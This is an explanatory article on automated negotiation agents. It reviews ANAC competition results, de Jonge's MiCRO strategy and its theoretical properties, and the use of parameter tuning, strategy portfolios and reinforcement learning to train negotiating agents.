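Some agents deliberately exploit opponents that adapt. *Evaluating practical negotiating agents* (Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues, 2013) describes how Gahboninho, a 2011 finalist, used its first offers to find out whether the opponent was trying to learn from its concessions. If the opponent seemed adaptive or willing to concede, Gahboninho then conceded almost nothing. If the opponent was more stubborn than Gahboninho, Gahboninho gave way to avoid a failed session. An adaptive agent would have done better against it by looking like a Hardliner.

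The 2011 results only partly support adapting within a session. Baarslag and colleagues found that the best agents exploited a simple opponent that conceded steadily. Against a Hardliner, performance was less closely related to how much an agent conceded. Some finalists took any deal they could get, while others preferred no agreement. The most adaptive strategies were robust across different opponents but did not necessarily win. HardHeaded won even though its designers had fixed its concession schedule in advance and let it adjust only for the discount factor.

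## The case for negotiating without an opponent model

HardHeaded won with a fixed concession schedule, but it still used a model of its opponent's preferences to choose its offers. Dave de Jonge's MiCRO (Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers) has no opponent model. In *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains Using the MiCRO Benchmark Strategy* (de Jonge, 2022), it matches or beats the leading agents from four years of ANAC.

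De Jonge observes that most successful ANAC entrants assume the opponent follows a fixed concession curve, predict how far it will concede, and never settle for less than that. This is the best response to an opponent that does follow such a curve, but it also rewards a Hardliner. An agent could adapt only down to some minimum utility, but the right minimum depends on the opponent's utility function, which the agent doesn't know. MiCRO arrives at such a minimum just by counting offers.

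### One new offer for another

Before the session, MiCRO sorts all possible deals from best to worst for itself. It needs only this ranking, not the exact utilities. During the session it counts the different deals it has proposed, m, and the different deals it has received, n. What it does on its turn depends on the two counts:

- If m ≤ n, the next deal on its list is due. MiCRO accepts the opponent's latest offer if that offer is at least as good as the deal due. Otherwise it proposes the deal due.
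- If m > n, MiCRO has already conceded enough. It accepts the latest offer if that offer is at least as good as the worst deal it has proposed so far. Otherwise it repeats one of its earlier proposals, chosen at random.

MiCRO never proposes or accepts a deal below its reservation value.

The rule resembles tit-for-tat but ignores the size of the opponent's concessions, because an agent that doesn't know the opponent's utilities can't measure how much the opponent gave up. When the ultrasound supplier changes its opening demand from delivery in six weeks to delivery in one, it gives up 0.10 in utility and the clinic gains 0.40. When it adds a three-year warranty instead, it gives up 0.30 and the clinic gains 0.10. A clinic that matched concessions by their value to itself would concede four times as much for the faster delivery as for the warranty, even though the supplier gave up less. MiCRO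 responds to either concession by moving one step down its list. It does the same when a new offer is worse for MiCRO than the previous one, since the opponent may still have given something up.

### Two MiCRO agents

Suppose there are five possible deals, and both agents get 0 if they fail to agree.

| Deal | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| b | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| c | 0.7 | 0.8 |
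| d | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| e | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The first agent's list runs from a to e and the second agent's from e to a. If both use MiCRO and the first agent opens, they reach a deal on the sixth turn.

| Turn | Agent | Latest offer (worth to this agent) | Deal due (worth to this agent) | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | – | a (1.0) | Proposes a |
| 2 | Second | a (0.1) | e (1.0) | Proposes e |
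| 3 | First | e (0.1) | b (0.8) | Proposes b |
| 4 | Second | b (0.6) | d (0.9) | Proposes d |
| 5 | First | d (0.3) | c (0.7) | Proposes c |
| 6 | Second | c (0.8) | c (0.8) | Accepts c |

If the second agent opens, the offers are e, a, d, b and c, and the first agent accepts c. This deal has the highest product of gains, 0.56, so the agents find the Nash solution among the five deals without knowing anything about each other's preferences.

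In the ultrasound scenario, two MiCRO agents also reach the Nash solution if the supplier makes the first offer. After each agent has made four offers, the supplier accepts a deal of €22,000, one week and one year, worth 0.65 to the clinic and 0.60 to the supplier.

If the clinic opens, the supplier receives the same proposal one step too early and refuses it, because its own next deal is still worth 0.70. The clinic then makes the "unfortunate step" described by Hindriks and Tykhonov and offers a deal worth 0.60 to itself and only 0.10 to the supplier. The clinic loses a turn but no utility. The supplier now has two deals tied for fifth place on its list, each worth 0.60 to it. It might propose the one it just refused, which would give the clinic 0.65. It might instead propose €24,000, one week and three years, which the clinic would also accept because its own next deal is worth 0.50. The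 clinic would then get 0.15 less, with no benefit to the supplier.

The supplier could avoid this waste with a preference model or with a simpler rule. Before proposing a deal that is no better for itself than one it has already refused, it would return to the refused deal.

### Consistent opponents

This habit is part of what de Jonge calls consistency. In de Jonge's example, a seller asks for $100, a buyer offers $75, and the seller then drops the price to $50. That makes no sense, because the buyer has already shown they are willing to pay $75. Even if the buyer's offer no longer stands, the seller should at least propose $75 before going lower.

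A consistent agent avoids three kinds of mistake:

- It doesn't propose a deal after refusing one that was at least as good for itself, unless it has since proposed the refused deal.
- It doesn't accept a deal after refusing a better one, with the same exception.
- It doesn't refuse a deal that is at least as good for itself as one it has already proposed.

The supplier breaks the first rule if it proposes €24,000 and three years. MiCRO is always consistent when its ranking has no ties, because it works down it in order and accepts any offer at least as good as one it has already made. De Jonge considers it reasonable to assume that most agents are consistent most of the time. A Random Walker is an exception because it constantly breaks the first rule.

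### Why MiCRO is a best response to itself

In a follow-up paper, *Theoretical Properties of the MiCRO Negotiation Strategy* (2024), de Jonge proved that under certain conditions MiCRO is a best response to itself among consistent strategies. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) states that these conditions typically hold in ANAC.

The five deals illustrate the idea behind the proof. Suppose the second agent wants d, worth 0.9 to it, instead of c, worth 0.8, and knows that the first agent uses MiCRO. MiCRO will not propose or accept d until it has received three different offers, and by then it will already have proposed c. The second agent therefore has to refuse c. If it is consistent, it can do so only if it has never proposed c or anything it likes less. After refusing, it still can't propose anything it likes less than c without first proposing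 c, which MiCRO would accept. It can therefore offer only d and e, and MiCRO never goes beyond c because it would need a third offer to do so.

The same argument works for longer lists. Let i be the smallest number for which the two agents' top i deals have a deal in common. In the example, i = 3 and the common deal is c. At most i − 1 deals are better for the opponent than the common deal, so a consistent opponent that wants one of them has at most i − 1 different offers to make, too few to push MiCRO below the top i of its own list. None of the deals in MiCRO's top i is better for the opponent than the common one, because any such deal would also be in the opponent's top i and so would be common to both. The opponent can therefore do no better than the common deal, which it can get by using MiCRO itself.

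This reasoning assumes that neither ranking has ties, that both agents prefer the common deal to no deal, that delay does not make a deal worth less, and that there is enough time to reach the common deal. It also assumes that the sets first overlap in a single deal. If deal d did not exist, the top three deals on the two lists would have both b and c in common. If the first agent made the opening offer, two MiCRO agents would then settle on c, giving the first agent 0.7. But if the first agent refused c and repeated b, the second would accept, and the first would get 0.8. In such cases a consistent opponent can gain by departing from MiCRO's rule, but it can never get more than the better of the two common deals.

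MiCRO against MiCRO is not a subgame-perfect equilibrium, because MiCRO can make choices that hurt its own payoff at points that two MiCRO agents never reach. Suppose the second agent proposes e on every turn, and the first agent, which uses MiCRO, makes the last move of the session. The first agent has conceded only as far as b, so it rejects e and gets nothing, although accepting would have given it 0.1. As with the Hardliner, a player free to reconsider at this point would accept.

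### How an inconsistent opponent can win more

De Jonge concedes that an opponent can do better against MiCRO if it knows MiCRO's utilities in detail and acts inconsistently. For example, with the same five deals, the first agent again uses MiCRO, and the second agent tries to get d.

| MiCRO proposes | Second agent's reply | MiCRO's next deal |
|---|---|---|
| a | Proposes c, worth 0.7 to MiCRO | b (0.8), so it refuses c |
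| b | Proposes d, worth 0.3 to MiCRO | c (0.7), so it refuses d |
| c | Refuses c and proposes e, worth 0.1 to MiCRO | d (0.3), so it refuses e |
| d | Accepts d | – |

The second agent gets 0.9 instead of 0.8, and MiCRO gets 0.3 instead of 0.7. The second agent does this by proposing c early, before MiCRO will accept it, and then rejecting c when MiCRO proposes it later. The early proposal counts as a concession, so MiCRO responds by moving one step down its list.

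Larger scenarios contain many deals that are poor for both sides, and an opponent can offer these as decoys. It has to choose them carefully, because MiCRO will accept a decoy that happens to be the next deal on its list, leaving the opponent with a poor deal. Suppose the opponent picks decoys at random from the deals MiCRO has not yet proposed. In a large scenario, the chance that MiCRO has accepted one by the time it has gone through a tenth of its list is about 10 per cent. An opponent that has MiCRO's utilities can avoid this and calculate how many decoys it needs. MiCRO's proposals are ideal data for a preference model, because they reveal its favourite deals in almost perfect order.

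One possible repair, which requires no opponent model, is for MiCRO to stop counting a proposal as a concession if the opponent later refuses the same deal. In the example, MiCRO would stop counting c when the second agent refused it. That would leave only two valid offers, d and e, so MiCRO would stay at c.

This repair does not catch every decoy. If there is a sixth deal, f, worth 0.2 to each agent, the second agent can answer a with e, answer b with f, refuse c and then propose d, which MiCRO accepts because it has now received three different offers. The second agent has never refused one of its own proposals. To rule out f as a concession, MiCRO would need a preference model showing that the second agent likes f less than the deals it has refused. A fixed minimum on what MiCRO accepts would also limit the loss, but a designer would need some information about the opponent's utilities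 to set it well.

### Results against leading agents

De Jonge tested MiCRO against the top three or four agents from each of four ANAC contests. Each session had a 180-second deadline, and each pair of agents met at least three times in every scenario. The table compares MiCRO's average utility with that of the best other agent, with and without the sessions in which an agent faced a copy of itself.

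| Opponents | Scenarios | MiCRO, with copies | Best other agent, with copies | MiCRO, without copies | Best other agent, without copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top four of 2012 | 9 | 0.689 | 0.66 | 0.663 | 0.66 |
| Top three of 2013 | 18 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Top three of 2018 | 18 | 0.667 | 0.654 | 0.641 | 0.636 |
| Top three of 2019 | 12 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The averages support a more modest claim than De Jonge's conclusion that MiCRO "clearly outperforms" all these agents. Excluding sessions between copies of the same agent, MiCRO's lead is never more than about 0.02, and it shares first place in two of the four tests. Much of its advantage comes from sessions against itself. In the 2018 test, two MiCRO agents averaged 0.745 each, while MiCRO and its closest rival, Beta One, scored 0.685 and 0.686 against each other. Still, MiCRO did at least as well as agents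 that use elaborate prediction methods, although the only thing it considers about its opponent is whether the opponent's offers are new.

The tests with the 2018 and 2019 agents are also a less fair comparison than those with the 2012 and 2013 agents, which were designed for ordinary two-party sessions. The 2018 agents were built for three-party negotiations, and the 2019 agents for a contest in which they knew only part of their own preferences. De Jonge gave the 2019 agents full rankings and left out the larger scenarios because one agent, KakeSoba, crashed whenever there were more than 1,000 possible deals.

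The case for MiCRO is stronger when designers can choose which agent to enter. A tournament average weights every opponent equally, although few people would keep using an agent known to be weak. De Jonge therefore also treated each table of average scores as the payoffs of a game in which two players each choose one of the tested agents. A Nash equilibrium of this game is called an empirical Nash equilibrium because the payoffs are measured. In all four tests, it is an equilibrium for both players to choose MiCRO, meaning that neither can improve their average score by switching to another tested agent.

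In three of the tests this is the only equilibrium in which neither player chooses at random. The 2018 test has a second, in which both players choose Beta One and get 0.708 each, less than the 0.745 they would get if both chose MiCRO. It also has an equilibrium in which each player picks MiCRO with 28 per cent probability and Beta One otherwise, and gets 0.702 on average. These results apply only to the four or five agents in each test, and a new agent could change any of them.

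MiCRO's tiny concessions did not hurt its performance, because it spends no time updating an opponent model. In the largest scenario, with 390,625 possible deals, two MiCRO agents always reached agreement within 80 seconds.

### What MiCRO leaves on the table

All the opponents in these tests had finished near the top of a contest, which favours MiCRO. In the note accompanying MiCRO's entry in the 2022 competition, de Jonge warned that it might not rank high in a tournament that also included weak agents, because other agents would score higher against them.

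MiCRO can't distinguish an opponent that is about to give up everything from one that has almost reached its limit. In the example with five deals, suppose the second agent proposes e first, makes a different offer on each turn, and would accept b halfway through the session and a at the very end. A Hardliner in the first agent's place would hold out for a and get 1.0. MiCRO answers each new offer with a new offer of its own, so it soon proposes b and gets at most 0.8 when the second agent accepts.

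MiCRO benefits when an opponent gives in immediately, because MiCRO's first proposal is its favourite deal. In the 2019 test it averaged 1.000 against an agent called SAGA, but two of the other agents did too, so this gave MiCRO no lead over them.

Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues report that MiCRO finished ninth of 19 in the 2022 league, although a later analysis found that it formed the best empirical equilibrium among the entrants. MiCRO came second of 15 in 2023.

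### Negotiations among three parties

With more than two parties, MiCRO needs a new rule for when to concede, because there is no longer a single opponent whose offers it can count. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues considered three rules, which compare the number of different proposals MiCRO has made with the highest, average or lowest number among its opponents.

With several opponents, MiCRO could compare the number of offers it has made with the highest, average or lowest number made by its opponents. The first two options were rejected because a stubborn agent could exploit them. Suppose two MiCRO agents use the highest number and the third party is a Hardliner. The MiCRO agents answer each other's new offers with new offers of their own, so they keep conceding while the Hardliner concedes nothing, until one of them proposes a deal that is excellent for the Hardliner and poor for them both.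 The average has a similar weakness. With the lowest number, MiCRO makes a new offer only if every opponent has made at least as many as it has.

This third rule can cause a deadlock, even among three MiCRO agents. Suppose the second agent has made one offer fewer than the others. The first agent repeats an old offer while it waits for the second to catch up. This offer is worth more to the second agent than its own next proposal, so it accepts instead of making a new one. The third agent rejects the offer and also repeats an old one, because the second agent's offer count has not changed. The three can repeat this cycle until the deadline.

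The solution is to count every deal an agent has proposed or accepted. In this protocol, accepting an offer commits an agent just as much as proposing it, so both are concessions. The second agent's acceptance now raises its count, and the other two start conceding again. The original MiCRO did not need this change because any acceptance ends a two-party negotiation.

Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues tested the new version against the winners of the three-party contests of 2015, 2017 and 2018, using ten scenarios from 2015. They could not run the 2016 winner in their software. The four agents can form 20 groups of three if copies are allowed, and each group negotiated six times in every scenario so that its members played every role.

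| Agent | Average utility | Average when a deal was made | Sessions with a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiCRO | 0.814 | 0.875 | 92.6% |
| AgreeableAgent2018 | 0.805 | 0.817 | 98.3% |
| PonPoko (2017) | 0.796 | 0.881 | 89.6% |
| Atlas3 (2015) | 0.758 | 0.765 | 99.0% |

MiCRO came first, but its lead over AgreeableAgent2018 may be due to chance. PonPoko got slightly more out of each deal than either of them, but more of its negotiations ended without a deal.

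The results also confirm that MiCRO is a poor exploiter. In sessions with two copies of AgreeableAgent2018, PonPoko averaged 0.918 and MiCRO 0.861. A player whose two opponents use MiCRO does best by choosing MiCRO too, so three MiCRO agents form an equilibrium, with 0.837 each. Three copies of PonPoko form another, with 0.746 each. When the other two parties are one MiCRO and one PonPoko, however, MiCRO is the worst choice of the four. It averages 0.631, while AgreeableAgent2018 averages 0.701. This is probably because one tough party is enough to stop every MiCRO agent from conceding, so more sessions end without a deal.

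### Balanced scenarios

The best-response theorem explains why an opponent can't easily beat MiCRO, but not why MiCRO's deals are good, which depends on the scenario. De Jonge calls the first deals that the two agents' lists have in common the balance set, and uses them to derive a balance value for each agent. MiCRO finds this limit by counting offers, and against a consistent opponent it never agrees to a deal worth less to it than its balance value.

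A scenario is balanced if the agents' balance values are close to their utilities under a good and fair deal, such as the Nash solution. De Jonge measures the difference between each agent's balance value and its utility under the Nash solution, and uses the larger difference as the score. In the first five-deal example, the balance values are 0.7 and 0.8, the same as the agents' utilities under the Nash solution, so the score is 0, a perfect match.

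Balance requires a kind of symmetry. De Jonge shows that if an efficient deal has the same position on both agents' lists, its utilities are exactly the balance values. In the example, c is third on both lists. The symmetry breaks if we add two variants of a, one worth 0.98 to the first agent and 0.05 to the second, and the other worth 0.96 and 0.04. Neither variant has any chance of becoming the final deal, but the first agent can now make three proposals before it has to offer b, and in that time the second agent has to propose e, d and then c. The two MiCRO agents settle on b instead of c. The first agent's utility rises from 0.7 to 0.8 and the second agent's falls from 0.8 to 0.6, which gives a score of 0.2.

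The Nash solution is still c, because one of Nash's conditions is that deals nobody would choose must not affect the result. MiCRO violates this condition because it counts deals without measuring how much they differ in utility. An agent with many nearly equal favourites can make many small concessions, while an opponent with only a few has to make large ones.

Most ANAC scenarios do not have this problem. Of the 35 handmade scenarios from 2012 and 2013, 29 score at most 0.10, and 20 of those score at most 0.05. De Jonge found this surprising and saw no obvious reason for it.

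The score also depends on which deal counts as ideal. In the ultrasound scenario, the balance values equal those of the Nash solution, 0.65 for the clinic and 0.60 for the supplier. The deal with the highest total is worth 0.40 to the clinic and 0.90 to the supplier, and measured against that deal the score is 0.30. The Nash solution is probably the more relevant comparison for two self-interested agents without side payments, because the clinic has no reason to give up 0.25 for the supplier's benefit. A firm that owned both agents would prefer the deal with the higher total, 1.30 instead of 1.25.

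### Useless models or easy tests

MiCRO's success could mean that opponent models add little in general, or only that they add little in the scenarios tested. De Jonge argues for the second explanation and still regards opponent modelling as "an essential aspect of automated negotiation". Designers had taken the success of modelling agents in ANAC as evidence for their models. That evidence is much weaker if an agent without a model does as well in the same scenarios.

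The figures on how balanced the scenarios are support this view. In a balanced scenario, two agents can reach a nearly ideal deal by taking equal numbers of steps down their lists, so an opponent model can add little. In an unbalanced scenario, an agent that faces MiCRO may get much less than it would under the Nash solution, and an agent that itself follows MiCRO's rule cannot detect this. A better test of modelling would therefore include many unbalanced scenarios. De Jonge suggests the more complex scenarios of the 2014 contest, in which utility functions were not additive, or the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate over joint moves. Researchers who keep using the simpler ANAC scenarios should at least include MiCRO in the comparison.

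The experiments also can't isolate the value of an opponent model, because they compare whole agents with different rules for conceding and accepting. A model might improve MiCRO by breaking ties such as the ultrasound supplier's. Scenarios with thousands of deals contain many near-ties, and MiCRO works through them one at a time in the order of its own ranking. None of the experiments compared MiCRO with a version that used a model of the opponent's preferences to order such deals.

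Time is another limit. A scenario with ten issues and five values for each has 25 times as many deals as the largest one in de Jonge's tests. If the time to reach agreement grew in proportion, two MiCRO agents could need up to half an hour instead of 80 seconds. An agent that estimated which deals the opponent might accept could skip most of the list.

De Jonge intended MiCRO as a benchmark for judging other strategies, not for practical applications or negotiations with people. Its rule depends on opponents that make many offers. Against a person who made ten different offers in a scenario with 10,000 possible deals, MiCRO would never get past the eleventh deal on its list.

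## The case for training a strategy on many opponents

MiCRO does well against strong agents but cannot exploit weak ones, while agents that hold out for more do badly against opponents that never yield. If no strategy is best against every opponent, a designer can still look for the one that earns the most on average against the opponents it is likely to meet. The designer collects opponents and scenarios, and an optimiser tries out strategies on them to find the one with the highest average utility:

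O(θ) = (1/N) Σ o(θ, s)

Here θ is the strategy, s is one of N pairings of an opponent with a scenario, and o(θ, s) is the utility the strategy earns in that pairing.

In the example with deals A and C, the agent should insist on A if the probability of a Boulware, p, is above 1/3, but it cannot learn p from the session. Training supplies this information through the mix of opponents. If 60 per cent of them are Boulwares, insisting on A averages 0.54 and offering C averages 0.30, so the optimiser selects A without estimating p. Training also scores the whole agent on its results, so time lost to a slow opponent model lowers a strategy's score.

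### Tuning a hand-built agent

The simplest method keeps a conventional agent and lets an algorithm set its parameters. Earlier researchers had tried this with genetic algorithms, but mostly tested their agents against themselves or in one or two scenarios. Renting, Hoos and Jonker (2020), in *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies*, used a large and varied set of opponents. Their Dynamic Agent has 13 parameters: three for bidding, four for accepting and six for searching through the possible deals. It estimates the opponent's utilities with Agent Smith's frequency model and looks for the deal with the highest value of

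f(ω, t) = F(t) × u(ω) + (1 − F(t)) × fₙ(ω), with F(t) = δ × (1 − t^(1/e))

The weight on the agent's own utility, F(t), starts at δ and falls to 0 at the deadline. As in other time-dependent tactics, e controls how late it falls. The term fₙ measures the deal's appeal to the opponent in one of five ways. The simplest is to use the opponent's estimated utility.

The training set combined 20 opponents with 56 scenarios, which makes 1,120 pairings. With 60-second sessions, testing one strategy on all of them takes more than 18 hours. The total budget of 1,200 hours would have covered only 64 strategies. Renting and colleagues therefore used SMAC, a general-purpose tuning program that drops bad candidates early:

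1. It tries a combination of parameters on a few pairings and records the utilities.
2. It fits a model to all results so far, which predicts utility from the parameters and from features of the pairing.
3. It uses the model to pick promising new combinations.
4. It compares each new combination with the best one so far on the same pairings. If the new one falls behind, SMAC drops it. Otherwise, SMAC doubles the number of pairings and compares them again.

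The features describe the scenario (for example, the number of possible deals) and the opponent (for example, how far it usually concedes). The table shows average utilities in training and on a test set of 16 other opponents and 28 other scenarios.

| Parameters | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| From earlier literature | 0.533 | 0.563 |
| Tuned by hand | 0.769 | 0.763 |
| Tuned by SMAC without features (three runs) | 0.770–0.792 | 0.760–0.779 |
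| Tuned by SMAC with features (three runs) | 0.800–0.816 | 0.789–0.795 |

The best version beat hand-tuning by 0.047 in training and by 0.032 on the test set, so about two-thirds of the gain carried over. It also won a tournament against the 16 test opponents, scoring 0.795, while the runner-up, SimpleAgent, scored 0.756.

SMAC arrived at an extreme strategy, setting e to 0.00105, compared with 0.05 in the hand-tuned version. With 0.6 seconds of the session left, the agent has made almost none of its planned concession, and with 0.06 seconds left it has made only 39 per cent. It therefore bids like a Hardliner, but once 92.5 per cent of the time has passed, it accepts any offer at least as good as the average of the opponent's recent ones. A true Hardliner in the same tournament reached a deal in only half of its sessions and averaged 0.496, while the tuned agent reached a deal in 92 per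 cent.

### Choosing from a portfolio

A single tuned strategy is still a compromise between opponents that call for different treatment. A portfolio agent keeps several strategies and selects one for each session. Litan Ilany and Ya'akov Gal took this approach with MetaAgent, which competed in 2012 and 2013. They collected strategies from earlier contests and trained a classifier to predict which would do best. Renting writes that the classifier used features of the scenario and the opponent's first few moves. However, an earlier paper, *Automated Configuration and Usage of Strategy Portfolios for Bargaining* (Renting, Hoos and Jonker, 2022), describes a choice based on the scenario alone.

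A collection of old agents may have gaps because nobody designed them to complement one another. Renting and colleagues instead built a portfolio from the Dynamic Agent, using a method called HYDRA. It first runs SMAC as before to find the best single strategy. In every later run, a candidate's score for a pairing is the higher of its own utility and that of the strategy the current portfolio would select. A candidate therefore gains credit only where it improves on the portfolio.

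Suppose half of the opponents are flexible and half are stubborn, and the portfolio's first strategy earns 0.9 against the flexible ones and 0.5 against the stubborn ones, for an average of 0.70. Candidate A earns 0.8 and 0.55, and candidate B earns 0.4 and 0.7. HYDRA adds B because it would raise the portfolio's average to 0.80, while A would raise it only to 0.725. It does so even though A has the better average on its own, 0.675 against 0.55.

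Another program, AutoFolio, then trains a selector to choose a strategy from the features of each pairing. The 20 training opponents came from the 2014 to 2016 contests. The test opponents were 14 agents from 2017 and the two versions of MetaAgent. In the table, "perfect choice" is the result of always picking the best strategy in the portfolio.

| Strategies | Perfect choice, training | Selector, training | Perfect choice, test | Selector, test |
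|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.815 | 0.815 | 0.742 | 0.742 |
| 2 | 0.870 | 0.865 | 0.824 | 0.785 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.869 | 0.832 | 0.776 |
| 4 | 0.879 | 0.868 | 0.840 | 0.784 |

With two strategies, the selector achieved 91 per cent of the possible gain in training but only 52 per cent on the test set. The strategies were still useful against new opponents, but the selector was worse at choosing between them, even though it had data about each test opponent from ten earlier sessions per scenario.

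In a tournament, the agent had to collect these data itself, so it used the best single strategy in its first two sessions with each opponent and then began to choose among three strategies. It won with an average of 0.788, ahead of 0.752 for MetaAgent and 0.746 for MetaAgent2013. (Its lead over the runner-up, MetaAgent, was 4.8 per cent. The paper gives 5.6 per cent, which is the lead over MetaAgent2013.) The success of the two older agents is perhaps better evidence for portfolios, because they chose among strategies from 2012 or earlier and still finished ahead of all 14 agents from 2017.

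### Learning by trial and error

Both of these methods depend on the formula inside the Dynamic Agent or on strategies that people have already written, but reinforcement learning can do without them. A program called a policy starts by acting more or less randomly and gradually favours the actions that lead to higher rewards. The designer has to define the state (what the policy observes), the action (what it can do) and the reward.

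The reward is usually the utility of the deal, or zero if there is none. The state and the action are harder to define, because an ordinary neural network needs inputs and outputs of fixed size, while scenarios differ in their numbers of issues and values. *RLBOA* (Bakker, Hammond and colleagues, 2019) solved this by compressing both. Its policy observes only the time and the utilities of the last few offers, and decides only how much utility to demand next. Hand-written rules turn this demand into an offer and decide when to accept. The policy can be used in different scenarios, but it cannot learn anything about individual issues. Other researchers kept all the details and trained a policy for one fixed scenario, so it could not be used in any other.

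Renting, Moerland and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Negotiation Strategies with End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, avoided both limits by representing the scenario as a graph. The ultrasound scenario would have 11 nodes: one for the whole negotiation, one for each of the three issues and one for each of the seven values. The central node connects to the issues, and each issue connects to its values. The nodes hold the following data:

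- The central node holds the number of issues and the share of time that has passed.
- Each issue node holds the issue's weight and its number of values.
- Each value node holds the value's score for the agent, whether each side's last offer included it, and how often each side has offered it.

A graph neural network processes these data in four layers. In each layer, every node combines its own data with its neighbours', giving each neighbour a learned weight. Information about a price needs all four layers to reach a delivery time, passing through the price node, the central node and the delivery node. The network then applies the same function to every value node to score it for the next offer, and uses the central node to calculate the probability of accepting. With ten issues and five values each, it needs only 50 value scores, although there are almost ten million possible deals.

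The researchers trained the network with Proximal Policy Optimisation. The policy plays a batch of sessions, each with a random opponent and a newly generated scenario of 200 to 1,000 deals. The algorithm compares each session's result with the network's prediction, then raises the probability of moves that led to better results than predicted and lowers the probability of the others. It limits the size of each change, because a few lucky sessions could otherwise distort the policy. Each training run covered two million moves, and the researchers repeated the training ten times from different random starting points.

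The first experiments used four simple opponents: a Boulware, a Conceder, an agent that conceded at a steady rate, and one that made random offers and accepted any offer worth more than 0.6 to it. The policy did well against all four in scenarios it had not been trained on.

### A poor result against competition agents

Renting and colleagues then added the 2022 ANL entrants to the training and test opponents. The policy did much worse, even against the four simple agents. *ChargingBoul* reports that ChargingBoul averaged about 0.96 against it, the highest average of any opponent. Since a session without a deal is worth 0 and no deal is worth more than 1, at least about 96 per cent of these sessions must have ended in agreement. The policy therefore lost by agreeing to deals that gave ChargingBoul close to the maximum score.

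The policy had trained against the same agents, so unfamiliar opponents cannot explain this result. One reason Renting and colleagues suggest is that the graph records only the last offers and how often each value has appeared. It leaves out the order of earlier offers, which could show when an opponent began to concede. The policy therefore had little chance to tell opponents apart and adapt to them.

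Many competition agents play a game of chicken, in which each side waits for the other to yield. To learn to wait, a policy must refuse many offers before it receives any reward for doing so. If an untrained policy accepts with probability one half on each turn, it reaches its twentieth turn in only about one session in 500,000. Accepting a deal worth 0.1 also earns more than failing to agree, so the policy may learn to give in before it discovers that waiting can earn a higher reward. Renting and colleagues note that discouraging these standoffs might be better than training agents for them, since the standoffs are inefficient.

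### Learning from recorded sessions

Trial and error also requires many live sessions. Chen, Zhao and colleagues point out in *An Effective Negotiating Agent Framework based on Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that such sessions are expensive to collect in many realistic settings. Offline learning uses recorded sessions instead. However, the records only show the results of moves somebody made, so a policy may overrate an untried move and has no way to correct the mistake.

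*ANOTO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) combines the two approaches by training an agent offline and then continuing online against live opponents. The 2023 framework handles this transition with a component that mixes recorded and new experience. The component trains a network on equal amounts of each to estimate how closely a recorded move resembles the agent's current play.

ChargingBoul's designer reports that it finished tenth in ANOTO's tests against well-known agents, with an average score of 0.62. It had scored 0.724 in the 2022 league, so it probably faced stronger opponents or harder scenarios in those tests. Its low rank suggests that ANOTO's developers tested against strong agents, but doesn't show how well ANOTO would handle an opponent unlike those it trained on.

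Two later approaches address changes of opponent more directly. In *Pre-Trained Models and Fine-Tuning for Negotiation Strategies* (2025), Kobayashi and Fujita train a general model and then fine-tune it. They argue that a policy trained on a single agent may overfit to quirks that no longer help when the agent changes its strategy. In *An Autonomous Negotiating Agent Framework with Reinforcement Learning Based Strategies* (2021), Sengupta, Mohammad and Nakadai use a portfolio of learned policies. Their agent classifies its opponent and switches to a policy trained for that type.

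### Several deals in a row

A trained agent shared first place in the 2025 ANL, although the task differed from earlier years. One agent, the centre, negotiated with several others, the edges, one after another. It could not change a deal once made, and its utility depended on the combination of deals. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2025* (2025) gives the example of Claire, who wants to arrange dinners with two friends and phones Ace before Bo. A dinner on Tuesday alone is worth 0.7 to her, on Monday alone 0.5 and on Wednesday alone 0.4. Dinners on both Monday and Wednesday are worth 0.9, and any other pair 0.3.

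If Claire agrees on Tuesday with Ace, she can secure 0.7 by making no arrangement with Bo. If she agrees on Monday, she gets 0.9 if Bo accepts Wednesday and 0.5 if they make no arrangement. Monday is better if Bo is more than 50% likely to accept Wednesday.

In *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*, Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026) sort the entrants by how they handled such uncertainty. Pessimistic agents assumed they would make no further deals, so they would value Monday at 0.5 and choose Tuesday. Optimistic agents assumed everything would go to plan, so they would value Monday at 0.9. Contingent agents estimated the probabilities of later deals, which takes far more computation because five negotiations, each with 1,000 possible deals, have 10¹⁵ combinations.

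Seventeen teams entered and twelve reached the final. Each agent played both roles, and its final score was the average of its utilities as centre and as edge.

| Agent | Centre | Edge | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUFL | 0.714 | 0.084 | 0.399 |
| SAC Agent | 0.733 | 0.064 | 0.399 |
| UFunAtAgent | 0.686 | 0.078 | 0.382 |

RUFL, from Rutgers University, was a contingent agent. In the results presentation, *Automated Negotiation League 2025* (Florijn, Mohammad and Baarslag, 2025), its designers explain that it builds a tree of possible future deals and works backwards to estimate the value of each current deal. It uses a softmax function to give each deal a probability proportional to e^(v/T), where v is the deal's estimated value. The temperature T controls how strongly the function favours high values. With T = 0.2, RUFL would give Wednesday a probability of 0.84 once Claire had agreed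 on Monday, and would value Monday at 0.83 and Tuesday at 0.61. RUFL calculates these probabilities from Claire's preferences alone, without any information about Bo. If the tree becomes too large, RUFL stops at a certain depth and assumes that no further deals will follow.

RUFL then uses these values to bargain with the current opponent. It assumes that the opponent follows a time-dependent concession curve. Until the last step, RUFL rejects every offer, asks for deals of high value to itself and fits a curve to the estimated value of the opponent's offers. At the last step, it proposes a deal worth as much as the curve predicts the opponent will concede by the deadline.

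SAC Agent, from the University of Tehran, used reinforcement learning more narrowly, to control its rate of concession along a time-dependent curve. The training method, Soft Actor-Critic, uses one network to choose actions and another to estimate how good they are. It also rewards the first network for keeping some randomness in its choices, so that it continues to explore. SAC Agent was pessimistic, yet it had the highest centre score in the final. In these scenarios, conceding at the right rate may have mattered more than planning ahead. But its edge score was the lowest of the twelve finalists, so the same training did not produce good results in both roles.

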